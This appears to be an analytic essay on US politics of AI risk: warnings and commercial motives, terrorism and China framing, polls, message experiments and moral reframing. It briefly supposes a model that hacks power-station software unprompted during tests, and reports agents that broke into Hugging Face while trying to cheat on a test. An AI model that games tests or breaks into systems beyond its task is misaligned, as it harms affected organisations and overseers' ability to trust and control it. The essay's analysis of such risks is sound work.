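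The objection that warnings serve a company's commercial interests is unrelated to party. Bristow and colleagues list several ways talk of extinction can help a company. It makes a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, which is the accelerationists' main complaint about Anthropic.

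Listeners can ignore a warning that a company would issue whether or not it was true, just as they can ignore a party's endorsement, but this doesn't mean the danger is invented. Independent evidence still counts, as do warnings from people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who used to work at Google.

A warning is also more credible when acting on it would hurt the company that issued it. A slowdown that applied to Anthropic would reduce its sales, whereas a licence fee of $10 million might be a small expense for the company but ruin a start-up. Reassurance about AI risks deserves the same scrutiny. Jensen Huang, one of the most prominent opponents of a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies that would have to slow down.

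## Fear of terrorists and rival states gaining powerful AI

Many warnings about AI concern an enemy, such as a terrorist group that wants a biological weapon or a Chinese government that wants to overtake the United States. Malicious groups and rival states are real dangers, but people who focus on them may stop asking whether anyone, including their own side, can control the most capable systems.

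### What AI offers malicious groups

The evidence of harm is strongest for cyberattacks and fraud. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on records of AI incidents up to August 2026 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and reports that cases of misuse are numerous, growing rapidly and causing substantial harm. The OECD finds these incidents through news reports, so growing press interest may explain part of the increase. Most fraudsters want money, so the count is weak evidence about terrorists.

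The evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes mostly from tests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which questions experts in several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. It describes AI as already being used in cyberweapons, but says only that AI could help non-experts make existing biological and chemical weapons and help experts make new ones.

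According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. OpenAI did this for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4. Both said they had no definitive evidence of the danger. Taking precautions against a danger that tests cannot rule out is sensible, but a politician who says that AI can now build biological weapons is claiming much more than the companies did.

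Safeguards on chatbots also cover only part of the problem. Scientists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and predict how pathogens behave, and one survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how much chatbots help novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus not known to cause disease. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other half had only the rest of the internet.

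| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row shows the trial's main measure, and the difference was well within what chance would produce. The difference in cell culture fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

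Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on its main measure. The researchers also decided on the pooled analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups said that YouTube had helped them most. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. The results could overstate or understate the risk from a terrorist group, because a group could recruit a trained biologist but would have to build the laboratory that these students were given.

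The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but failed to make an effective biological weapon. It did make the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It is therefore reasonable to fear small groups that want to kill strangers, and AI might remove some of the obstacles that Aum faced. But politicians can use a real threat to rally support for measures that do little to reduce it.

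### From whether anyone can control AI to who has it

Suppose a company discovers that its new model can break into the software that runs power stations, and that in some tests it did so without being asked. Senators first ask whether the company can control the model. Then an official announces that a terrorist group is trying to get hold of it.

With an enemy to think about, the senators start to ask who has the model instead of whether anyone can control it. If the danger depends on who has it, the model seems safe with an American company, so the unprompted break-ins drop out of the discussion. Support grows for building the next model before an enemy does, keeping the research secret, and watching people who might help the terrorists. A senator who still asks about the break-ins seems to be holding back her own side. Her opponents can ask why she wants to help terrorists, and colleagues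 who share her doubts may keep quiet.

The senators start from the mistaken assumption that a model is safe because its owner means well, but a model that its owner cannot control endangers the owner too.

No published work appears to set out this whole sequence for terrorism. The closest warning is about rival states. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make it harder to discuss openly how to manage AI, even if nobody was racing.

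Terrorists and rival states call for different responses. A terrorist group cannot afford to train a leading model, so it would have to steal one, download one or misuse one that a company offers to the public. Building better models faster would not prevent this, and would make the models it could steal more capable. Fear of terrorists is therefore a more natural argument for secrecy and surveillance than for racing. Fear of China is a more natural argument for racing, because a rival state can train its own models. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would help.

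| Measure | Against terrorists | Against a rival state | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI faster | Little help | May help | Leaves less time for testing |
| Protect models from theft | Helps | Helps | Helps if it also stops a model copying itself elsewhere |
| Monitor who uses AI and how | Helps | Little help | Little help unless it also covers the AI's own actions |
| Keep research secret | May help | May help | Makes outside checks harder |
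| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Helps | Little help | Helps |

Fear of terrorists can build support for measures that also reduce loss-of-control risk, especially testing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts terrorist misuse and loss of control under one heading, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", because a malicious person and an AI system with goals of its own could do mass harm with the same abilities. A politician who mentions terrorists may therefore still be discussing capabilities that matter for loss of control.

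### Changing only the name of the group

A speech might say, "This group is trying to get an AI model that could help it make a biological weapon, so the government must monitor who uses these models." The speaker could name jihadists, a far-right militia or a militant far-left group without changing another word. The table suggests how American listeners might react in each case, but its entries are based on reasoning rather than data.

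| Group named | Most likely to respond | Most likely to suspect the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Jihadists | Many people in both parties, perhaps more Republicans | Muslims who remember surveillance after 2001, and civil libertarians |
| A far-right militia | Democrats | Republicans who fear that officials will treat ordinary conservatives as extremists |
| A militant far-left group | Republicans | Democrats who fear that officials will treat protesters as extremists |

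The model can do the same things in all three versions, so a listener's view of its abilities should not change. Their estimate of the chance of an attack could reasonably change, because groups differ in money, skill and willingness to kill large numbers of people. But a listener who supports monitoring a group on the other side of politics, and opposes monitoring one closer to their own, is probably reacting to an outgroup (a group that people define themselves against). Some of that reaction may be identity-protective reasoning, though listeners can also reasonably worry about whom the government would monitor.

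A speaker who wants support from both parties has a reason to name a foreign enemy, since few American voters feel accused when someone denounces jihadists. This could mislead the public about who is most likely to misuse AI. For example, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, would not have fitted any row of the table.

In *How the Public Defines Terrorism* (2018), Huff and Kertzer showed Americans descriptions of violent incidents with randomly varied details and asked whether each incident was terrorism. The type of violence and the number of deaths affected the answers, but so did the attackers' identity and apparent motives. The experiment did not involve AI.

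No published study seems to have varied which group a warning about AI names as the threat and compared how each party's supporters responded. The nearest evidence is a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by AIPI, a group that advocates caution. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favoured a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, rather than moving as fast as possible to be first. The question gave the threat from these groups as a reason for caution, so mentioning terrorists does not always lead people to favour racing. But everyone got the same wording, so the poll cannot show whether the word "terrorists" made any difference.

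### The rally after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced the best-known American rally effect, a rise in support for leaders and strong measures after an outside attack or threat. Gallup measured President George W. Bush's approval at 51% just before the attacks, 86% within days and 90% later that month. For approval to reach 90%, most Democrats must have approved of a Republican president whose election many of them had bitterly disputed.

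Support for surveillance grew too. In October 2001 the Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's powers to monitor people. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) reports on a national survey that began two months after the attacks. People who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but those who distrusted the government were reluctant to give them up however threatened they felt.

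Some officials also treated doubt as disloyalty. In December 2001 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, told a Senate committee that the tactics of people who raised fears of lost liberty "only aid terrorists."

These events fit the later steps of the sequence well, but they followed an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. A warning that someone might misuse AI would have a much weaker effect. *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (Mueller, 1970), which began modern research on rallies, looked for them after international events that directly involved the president and were specific and dramatic. A deadly attack with an AI-designed weapon would meet these criteria, but a Chinese company's gradual progress in AI does not.

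Brody (1991) argued in *Assessing the President* that rallies also depend on the opposition. When opposition politicians hold back after a crisis, the public hears little criticism of the president and so supports him. If Brody is right, an AI attack in 2026 might not have produced a rally like the one in 2001, because Democrats could have blamed Trump within hours for opposing compulsory safeguards.

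The reaction might also depend on who carried out the attack. If investigators blamed a foreign group, the parties could unite against it. If an American militia had used an American model, each party could blame someone in the other's coalition.

### Whether fear of China unites the parties

*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick 2021) tested whether a foreign rival makes Americans put aside their differences, as politicians have long hoped. In a 2019 experiment, Americans read a summary of an intelligence assessment of China, which came from either nonpartisan experts or the Trump administration. The warning did not make Democrats and Republicans feel warmer towards each other. There were signs that it pushed their foreign policy views further apart when it came from the Trump administration.

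Researchers ran a larger version in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. One group read nothing. The others read a statement, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, that China was building a world-class military, stealing technology and subsidising its companies. All participants then gave their views on four policies: more military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries.

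This time the warnings moved both parties in the same direction. All 24 estimates of their effect, one for each combination of three messengers, four policies and two parties, were positive, though some were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither party turned against a policy because the warning came from the other party's leader, Biden or Trump.

The result most likely differed because both parties had come to see China as a threat by 2023. The warnings did not significantly increase how threatening people thought China was, so they may have worked mainly by reminding people of what they already believed.

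Two of the policies resemble steps people now propose for AI. Limiting scientific exchange is a form of secrecy, and paying companies in strategic industries can help them race. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fear of China can increase support for such measures in both parties, even though none of its questions was about advanced AI. Biden's warning had an especially large effect on Democrats' support for limiting scientific exchange, which brought them closer to Republicans.

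People who agree about a foreign threat can still dislike their political opponents. In the 2023 experiment, none of the warnings reduced any of the four measures of affective polarisation. Schwartz and Tierney (2024) did find a reduction, but they used a vivid warning with pictures and also told people that leaders of both parties agreed about the threat. An AI warning from only one party would lack that message of bipartisan agreement.

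### Extinction and China in the Politico poll

Politico polled Americans on the danger of AI and what to do about it. The London research firm Public First, which shares its name with the super PAC network, questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026. The results in the table come from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), which divides respondents into right and left by their 2024 presidential vote. The figures are percentages, and the fourth row adds up the first three.

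| View | All adults | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 20 | 17 | 26 |
| There is a moderate risk that it will | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| Any of these | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48 | 44 | 58 |
| Continue AI development | 31 | 40 | 28 |

In the poll, 61% of respondents on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They also favoured pausing development over continuing it by four points, though that lead could be due to chance. These results do not support the idea that people forget about the danger of AI when they think about China.

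China seems to affect how much people would give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico passage saying that respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Many people, especially Trump voters, also wanted to keep the country's lead. Wanting to keep the lead is reasonable for someone who believes that China would build the same dangerous systems with less care, but it makes less sense for someone who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, because winning the race would not save them.

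Goddard's headline overstates the poll's findings. The right and left were almost as far apart on the danger itself (11 points) as on a pause (14 points). A single poll also cannot show that fear of China caused either gap. People on the right may oppose a pause because Trump does or because they dislike regulation.

Other polls suggest that fear of China reduces support for a pause more than it reduces support for milder measures. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more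 likely than Democrats to favour rapid development, but most still favoured careful development. "Careful" development is probably more popular than a pause because hardly anyone has to give up anything definite to support it.

Many people want AI to be developed safely and also want their country to stay ahead of its rivals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but that people generally wanted development to slow down. The United States could do both only if China also slowed down or was already well behind. Politicians can therefore cite whichever finding suits them.

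Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow AI development, but 67% of adults disapproved of his performance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly fewer than half said it was very or extremely important for the government to compete with China on AI, while far more said the same of keeping AI under human control.

The public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm as the greater concern, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Fear of human enemies may have crowded out concern about loss of control, but it is just as likely that people are responding to the evidence, since criminals already use AI every day. Many Americans also expect a foreign attack, after which politicians would not have to explain who the enemy was. Semafor's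 *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that nearly 9 in 10 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the country within 20 years.

### When critics of AI become the enemy

People can also use fear of terrorism against those who warn about AI. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly broken glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

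Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama carried a document that named technology leaders, referred to "our impending extinction" and advocated killing, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. He pleaded not guilty. His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis and the state had overcharged him, according to ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so the allegations had not yet gone to trial.

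The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said the government would prosecute the case as domestic terrorism, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. The two federal charges were for attempting to destroy property with an explosive and possessing an unregistered destructive device. The state charges included attempted murder and arson. If the allegations are true, the accused tried to kill people for a political cause, and it is fair to call that "terrorism", though the word does not fairly describe the cause's other supporters.

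Moreno-Gama had only a slight connection to an organised group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he posted 34 messages over about two years in the public chat forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute also condemned the violence. Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over a gunshot near Altman's home, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Someone who wanted to describe a wave of anti-AI terrorism could easily have counted both incidents.

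Officials were more restrained. Missakian and the FBI spoke about the suspect and his alleged plans, and The Advocate reported that the authorities had found no clear partisan motive. Instead of blaming his critics, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

A later attack, or a less careful politician, could hurt critics of AI by shifting attention from whether their warnings are true to whether dangerous people believe them. A scientist who tells a committee that a model is dangerous might then have to spend her time explaining that she opposes violence. The Trump administration had already begun to describe some critics as outsiders by the autumn, when the Defense Department posted its slogan about "Americanism" and effective altruism.

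Some advocates have made this easier for their opponents. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after clips emerged of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn" the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Warnings of extinction don't have to include such language, but they raise a hard question for anyone who believes them, because violence can seem justified if it would save everyone.

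Transformer argues that political organising is the best protection against violence, since people who can vote, protest and lobby have other ways to act on their anger. Its evidence is that decades of climate activism have not led to many attacks on oil executives. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since a few people can commit violence on behalf of an otherwise peaceful movement. Many social media users praised the attack on Altman's home, although most of the comments Transformer quotes seem to come from people outside the AI safety movement.

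### AI systems as a common enemy

Democrats, Republicans and even rival governments might unite against an AI system that had escaped everyone's control, because it would threaten them all. When reporters asked Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about the AP-NORC poll, he mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, and said that people relate to that.

The idea has some experimental support. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reported six studies with more than 3,000 participants. People who were reminded of robot workers showed less prejudice towards other human groups, and the researchers concluded that thinking about robots had made them more aware of what all humans have in common. The studies focused on differences such as race and religion, so they do not show that Democrats and Republicans would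 like each other more. The China experiments suggest that the two groups might agree on a policy even if they did not.

The AIPI poll suggests that Americans may see the technology itself as the danger. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. However, an advocacy group wrote the question, and it is easier to agree that every country should hold back than to decide who would check that they do.

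An AI system can also do harm without being hostile. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test and showed no sign of hating anyone. People who expect a hostile machine may overlook the danger of a useful one that pursues the wrong goal. They may also want the armed forces to take charge of AI, which would bring back the secrecy that makes outside checks difficult.

Public reaction to an escaped AI system would also depend on who made it. If it came from OpenAI, many Democrats would probably blame a company they see as close to Trump. If it came from China, many Americans would treat its escape as a Chinese attack, even if the developers in Beijing were just as frightened. Any unity would depend on how quickly people learned that nobody controlled the system, and on whether they believed it.

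## How wording and messengers affect support across parties

A frame is a way of describing an issue that stresses some of its features and so suggests causes and remedies. For example, a speaker could describe the breach of Hugging Face in any of three ways, all at least partly accurate. Calling it a sign that people are losing control of AI might lead a listener to conclude that AI systems need an off switch. Calling it a case of a company testing a defective product might suggest that OpenAI should pay for the damage, and calling it proof that a few rich firms put everyone else at risk might suggest that the government should break OpenAI up.

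### Six frames for AI risk

| Frame | Main claim | Remedies it suggests | Whom it reaches | Distortion it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Advanced AI could kill everyone | A pause or a ban | People already worried about AI, more of them Democrats | Likelihood: a possible disaster may sound certain |
| Loss of human control | People may be unable to direct or stop AI | Safety tests, ways to shut systems down | Most supporters of both parties | Which harms: "control" can also mean control over one's job or data |
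| Jobs | AI will replace workers | Retraining, taxes on AI, reports on layoffs | Most supporters of both parties | Remedies: none of these makes a model safer |
| Child safety | Chatbots harm children | Age limits, liability | Both parties, especially women and older people | Which harms: attention may stay on chatbots |
| Corporate power | A rich few control AI and profit from it | Higher taxes, breaking up companies | Populists in both parties | Whom to believe: listeners may reject evidence because a company produced it |
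| Product safety | Companies should show that AI is safe before selling it | Tests, audits, liability | Most supporters of both parties | Likelihood: AI may sound like a product that a company can recall |

The last column is a judgement, and polls only partly support the fourth. Warnings about terrorists or China are also frames, and they tend to strengthen the case for secrecy or for racing to build advanced AI.

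The extinction and loss-of-control frames describe overlapping dangers, but in both parties, far fewer people see a high risk of extinction than want the government to keep AI under human control. People can want the government to do this without accepting any forecast of human extinction.

Listeners have to accept even less when AI is framed as a product safety issue, because they already expect companies to test cars and medicines. The comparison is weakest for the most serious harms. Liability makes a company pay after something goes wrong, but the company can't lose more than it owns, which limits the deterrent. If an AI system did $2 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $500 billion, the victims would never recover most of their losses. Speakers worried about catastrophe therefore also need to call for testing before release.

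Campaigners get conflicting advice about corporate power. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from narratives centred on corporate interests and inevitable harm. It suggests explaining how people can design AI openly, so that it reduces bias and helps marginalised communities. The institute drew on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans between December 2022 and August 2024. Its advice may suit a campaign against discrimination, but talk of racial bias tended to put off Republican state legislators, as it did in Idaho.

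### How far a news story moves opinion

In an American experiment in May 2024, 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. Another 829 also read a mock news article about its benefits, and another 877 read one about its risks. The articles were about 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care and education. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer, on scales from 1 to 7.

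| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a good effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Should the federal government regulate AI? | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The article on risks moved expectations twice as far as the article on benefits, but it moved support for regulation by only a fifth of a point. Each article combined several arguments, so the researchers could not tell which arguments persuaded people. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to read, so this rule removed nobody from it, and the groups may have differed in patience. The main results combine supporters of all parties.

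Shorter messages have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in which some people read a single sentence about either social progress or a "Pandora's box" of dangers that could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among people who read neither. The paper also reports that pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

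*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans, with predictions registered in advance. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, some read that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country, and others read nothing. All then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive message raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the negative message lowered it by 29.4.

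Policy views again changed less. The negative message raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. The positive message lowered it by 4.2 points, though this drop could be due to chance.

The negative message dealt only with energy and emissions, but it also increased pessimism about AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Anger about data centres might spread to other questions about AI in the same way. However, Brodeur and colleagues questioned people straight after they read the text, and did not list party among their measures.

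### Messages that might make people act

Campaigners want people to act on a message as well as agree with it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The four researchers work in advocacy and communications, two of them for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They have experience with campaigns, but they were also looking for a message to use in their own.

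The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each respondent saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

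Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly because Trump voters and the oldest respondents liked them. Messages about inequality and mental health did badly, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

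The lowest-ranked of the six themes may still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme, and one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers' focus groups suggest that fear for jobs may not lead to political action, because people often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The themes ranked differently in Britain. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposed message experiments in Britain and the United States, and a trial on 3,467 British adults followed in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. There is therefore better evidence that extinction is a weak message for mobilising people than that jobs are the strongest.

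Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, who regarded preventing extinction as a priority for society. But the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. If low estimates are the problem, evidence that the danger is real could help more than talking about something other than extinction.

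Warnings about extinction seem to distract people from AI's present harms less than AI ethics researchers feared. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

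### Support after hearing both sides

Most of these experiments did not show participants counterarguments. But the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 American adults a briefing and the best arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Respondents rated how convincing they found each argument before giving their own position on the proposal. The results, from July and August 2025, appear in the program's report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

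| Proposal | All adults in favour (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI programs pass a government test before use | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Let the government audit programs already in use | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| Make companies disclose how they trained a program, if asked | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74 | 75 | 77 |

The first three proposals covered AI that makes important decisions about people, in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. The tests would look for illegal behaviour, bias and security weaknesses, so the results have little direct bearing on loss of control. The treaty is more relevant, since one argument in its favour was that the weapons might get out of control.

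Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing. Many people must have accepted points on both sides before choosing regulation.

The gaps between the parties were tiny, and smaller than the gap in AIPI's poll about reviewing advanced models. Hearing both sides may have narrowed them, but the poll had no comparison group that heard neither. The two polls also described different kinds of AI. Perhaps more importantly, respondents were not told which party supported each proposal, which they would soon learn if the proposals were debated in Congress.

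Support for the test was higher among both Republicans and Democrats than overall, so it must have been lower among independents. If Republicans and Democrats each made up 40% of the sample, only about 65% of the rest were in favour. The sample came from volunteer online panels with a response rate of 7.9%, but similar results in 2024 suggest that the high support was not a fluke.

### Quotations without names

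The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked voters whether they agreed with five quotations about AI, without naming the speakers (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The survey of almost 6,200 Americans combined a national sample with larger samples from five Republican states and Michigan.

Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against working people and serves a rich elite. Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress drew 38% agreement, and David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies win drew 35%. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation had the least support, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

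The Pope's statement is also the easiest to accept, because it places demands only on AI developers and doesn't specify what they should do differently. Hawley's result is more informative, because a harsh attack on AI as a tool of the powerful had more support than any of the industry's arguments, though most voters did not endorse it.

The survey also asked when companies should face major fines or penalties.

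| What the AI did | Voters in favour of penalties (%) |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70 |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70 |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69 |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58 |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43 |

Voters supported penalties for a rogue AI system almost exactly as often as for a teenager's death. Loss of control may therefore be a weak message in the abstract but a much stronger one when a speaker describes a particular accident and a company that could have prevented it. However, supporting a penalty takes less commitment than campaigning for one.

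Toscano and Stone also report that about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Support was strong among both Trump and Harris voters. The institute had already campaigned against preemption, so it had a position to defend, but it published the weaknesses of its questions. Some respondents even complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI.

### Moral reframing

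Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the audience's values instead of one's own. American liberals tend to respond to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer noticed that most environmental messages were about harm. They wrote one about purity, which described pollution as contamination. Among people who read it, the usual gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. Their *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) reported six studies on other subjects. Conservatives were more supportive of universal health care after reading that uninsured people spread disease, and liberals were more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor and minority Americans advance.

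People rarely appeal to the other side's values without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument to persuade conservatives to accept same-sex marriage, fewer than one in ten appealed to conservative values. Conservatives asked to persuade liberals to support making English the official language appealed to liberal values no more often.

A supporter of safety tests could tell liberals that it is unfair for workers and poor communities to bear risks that companies create. She could argue for the same tests to conservatives by saying that parents have a duty to protect their families and that no company should gamble with the nation's security.

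The evidence is limited because participants read only one message, gave their opinions immediately and heard no reply from the other side. The arguments shifted average attitudes but did not convert most opponents. Feinberg and Willer did not study AI, and no published experiment appears to have tested moral reframing on AI's catastrophic risks. Some reframed arguments are also unpleasant, such as describing uninsured people as a source of infection, which may win votes for health care but leave listeners thinking worse of the uninsured.

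### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico who calls himself a conservative, warned about superintelligence at a conference of about 1,200 nationalist conservatives in Washington. The audience included members of Trump's administration. Miller later posted the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

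He began with extinction but said many people seemed unconcerned about it, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He argued that superintelligence would still ruin education, work, marriage and religion. Students would learn their values from machines, husbands would no longer support their families, and people would prefer artificial partners to real ones. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He rejected the argument that China would build superintelligence if America did not, saying the two countries were racing off a cliff. He wanted a worldwide halt, enforced by strict rules and treaties.

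Parts of Miller's argument are moral reframing. Few conservatives who value work for its dignity would be content with a welfare payment from an AI company, and Miller gave them a reason to object based on their own values. But he also appealed to dislike of an outgroup, calling AI developers "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith" and describing most of them as liberal atheists from the San Francisco area.

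Kaj Sotala wrote in a reply to geoffreymiller on the forum LessWrong that he had hoped the talk would look for common ground, but that much of it demonised anyone who builds AI. He worried that a liberal who read it might decide to support AI because conservatives hated it, or to build AI that would hurt conservatives. He suggested telling the audience that even liberals were worried about chatbots and relationships. Miller replied that he did not want AI safety to belong to either side, and that with liberals he would talk about economic inequality instead.

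Miller answers only part of the objection. Liberals have no reason to take offence when someone tells conservatives that work gives people dignity, but they do when he tells conservatives that liberals are building a false god. The talk also reached liberals in a harsher form. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* reproduces a news report that described the talk as a call for a literal "holy war", a phrase that does not appear in his text. The report also described how he later berated an executive of the software company Palantir in public.

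Nobody measured whether the talk changed any minds. Miller thought it had gone well because the audience asked good questions and conservative media followed up. Many people at the conference already distrusted technology companies, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that he persuaded them. It is also unclear whether he alienated anyone who would otherwise have helped.

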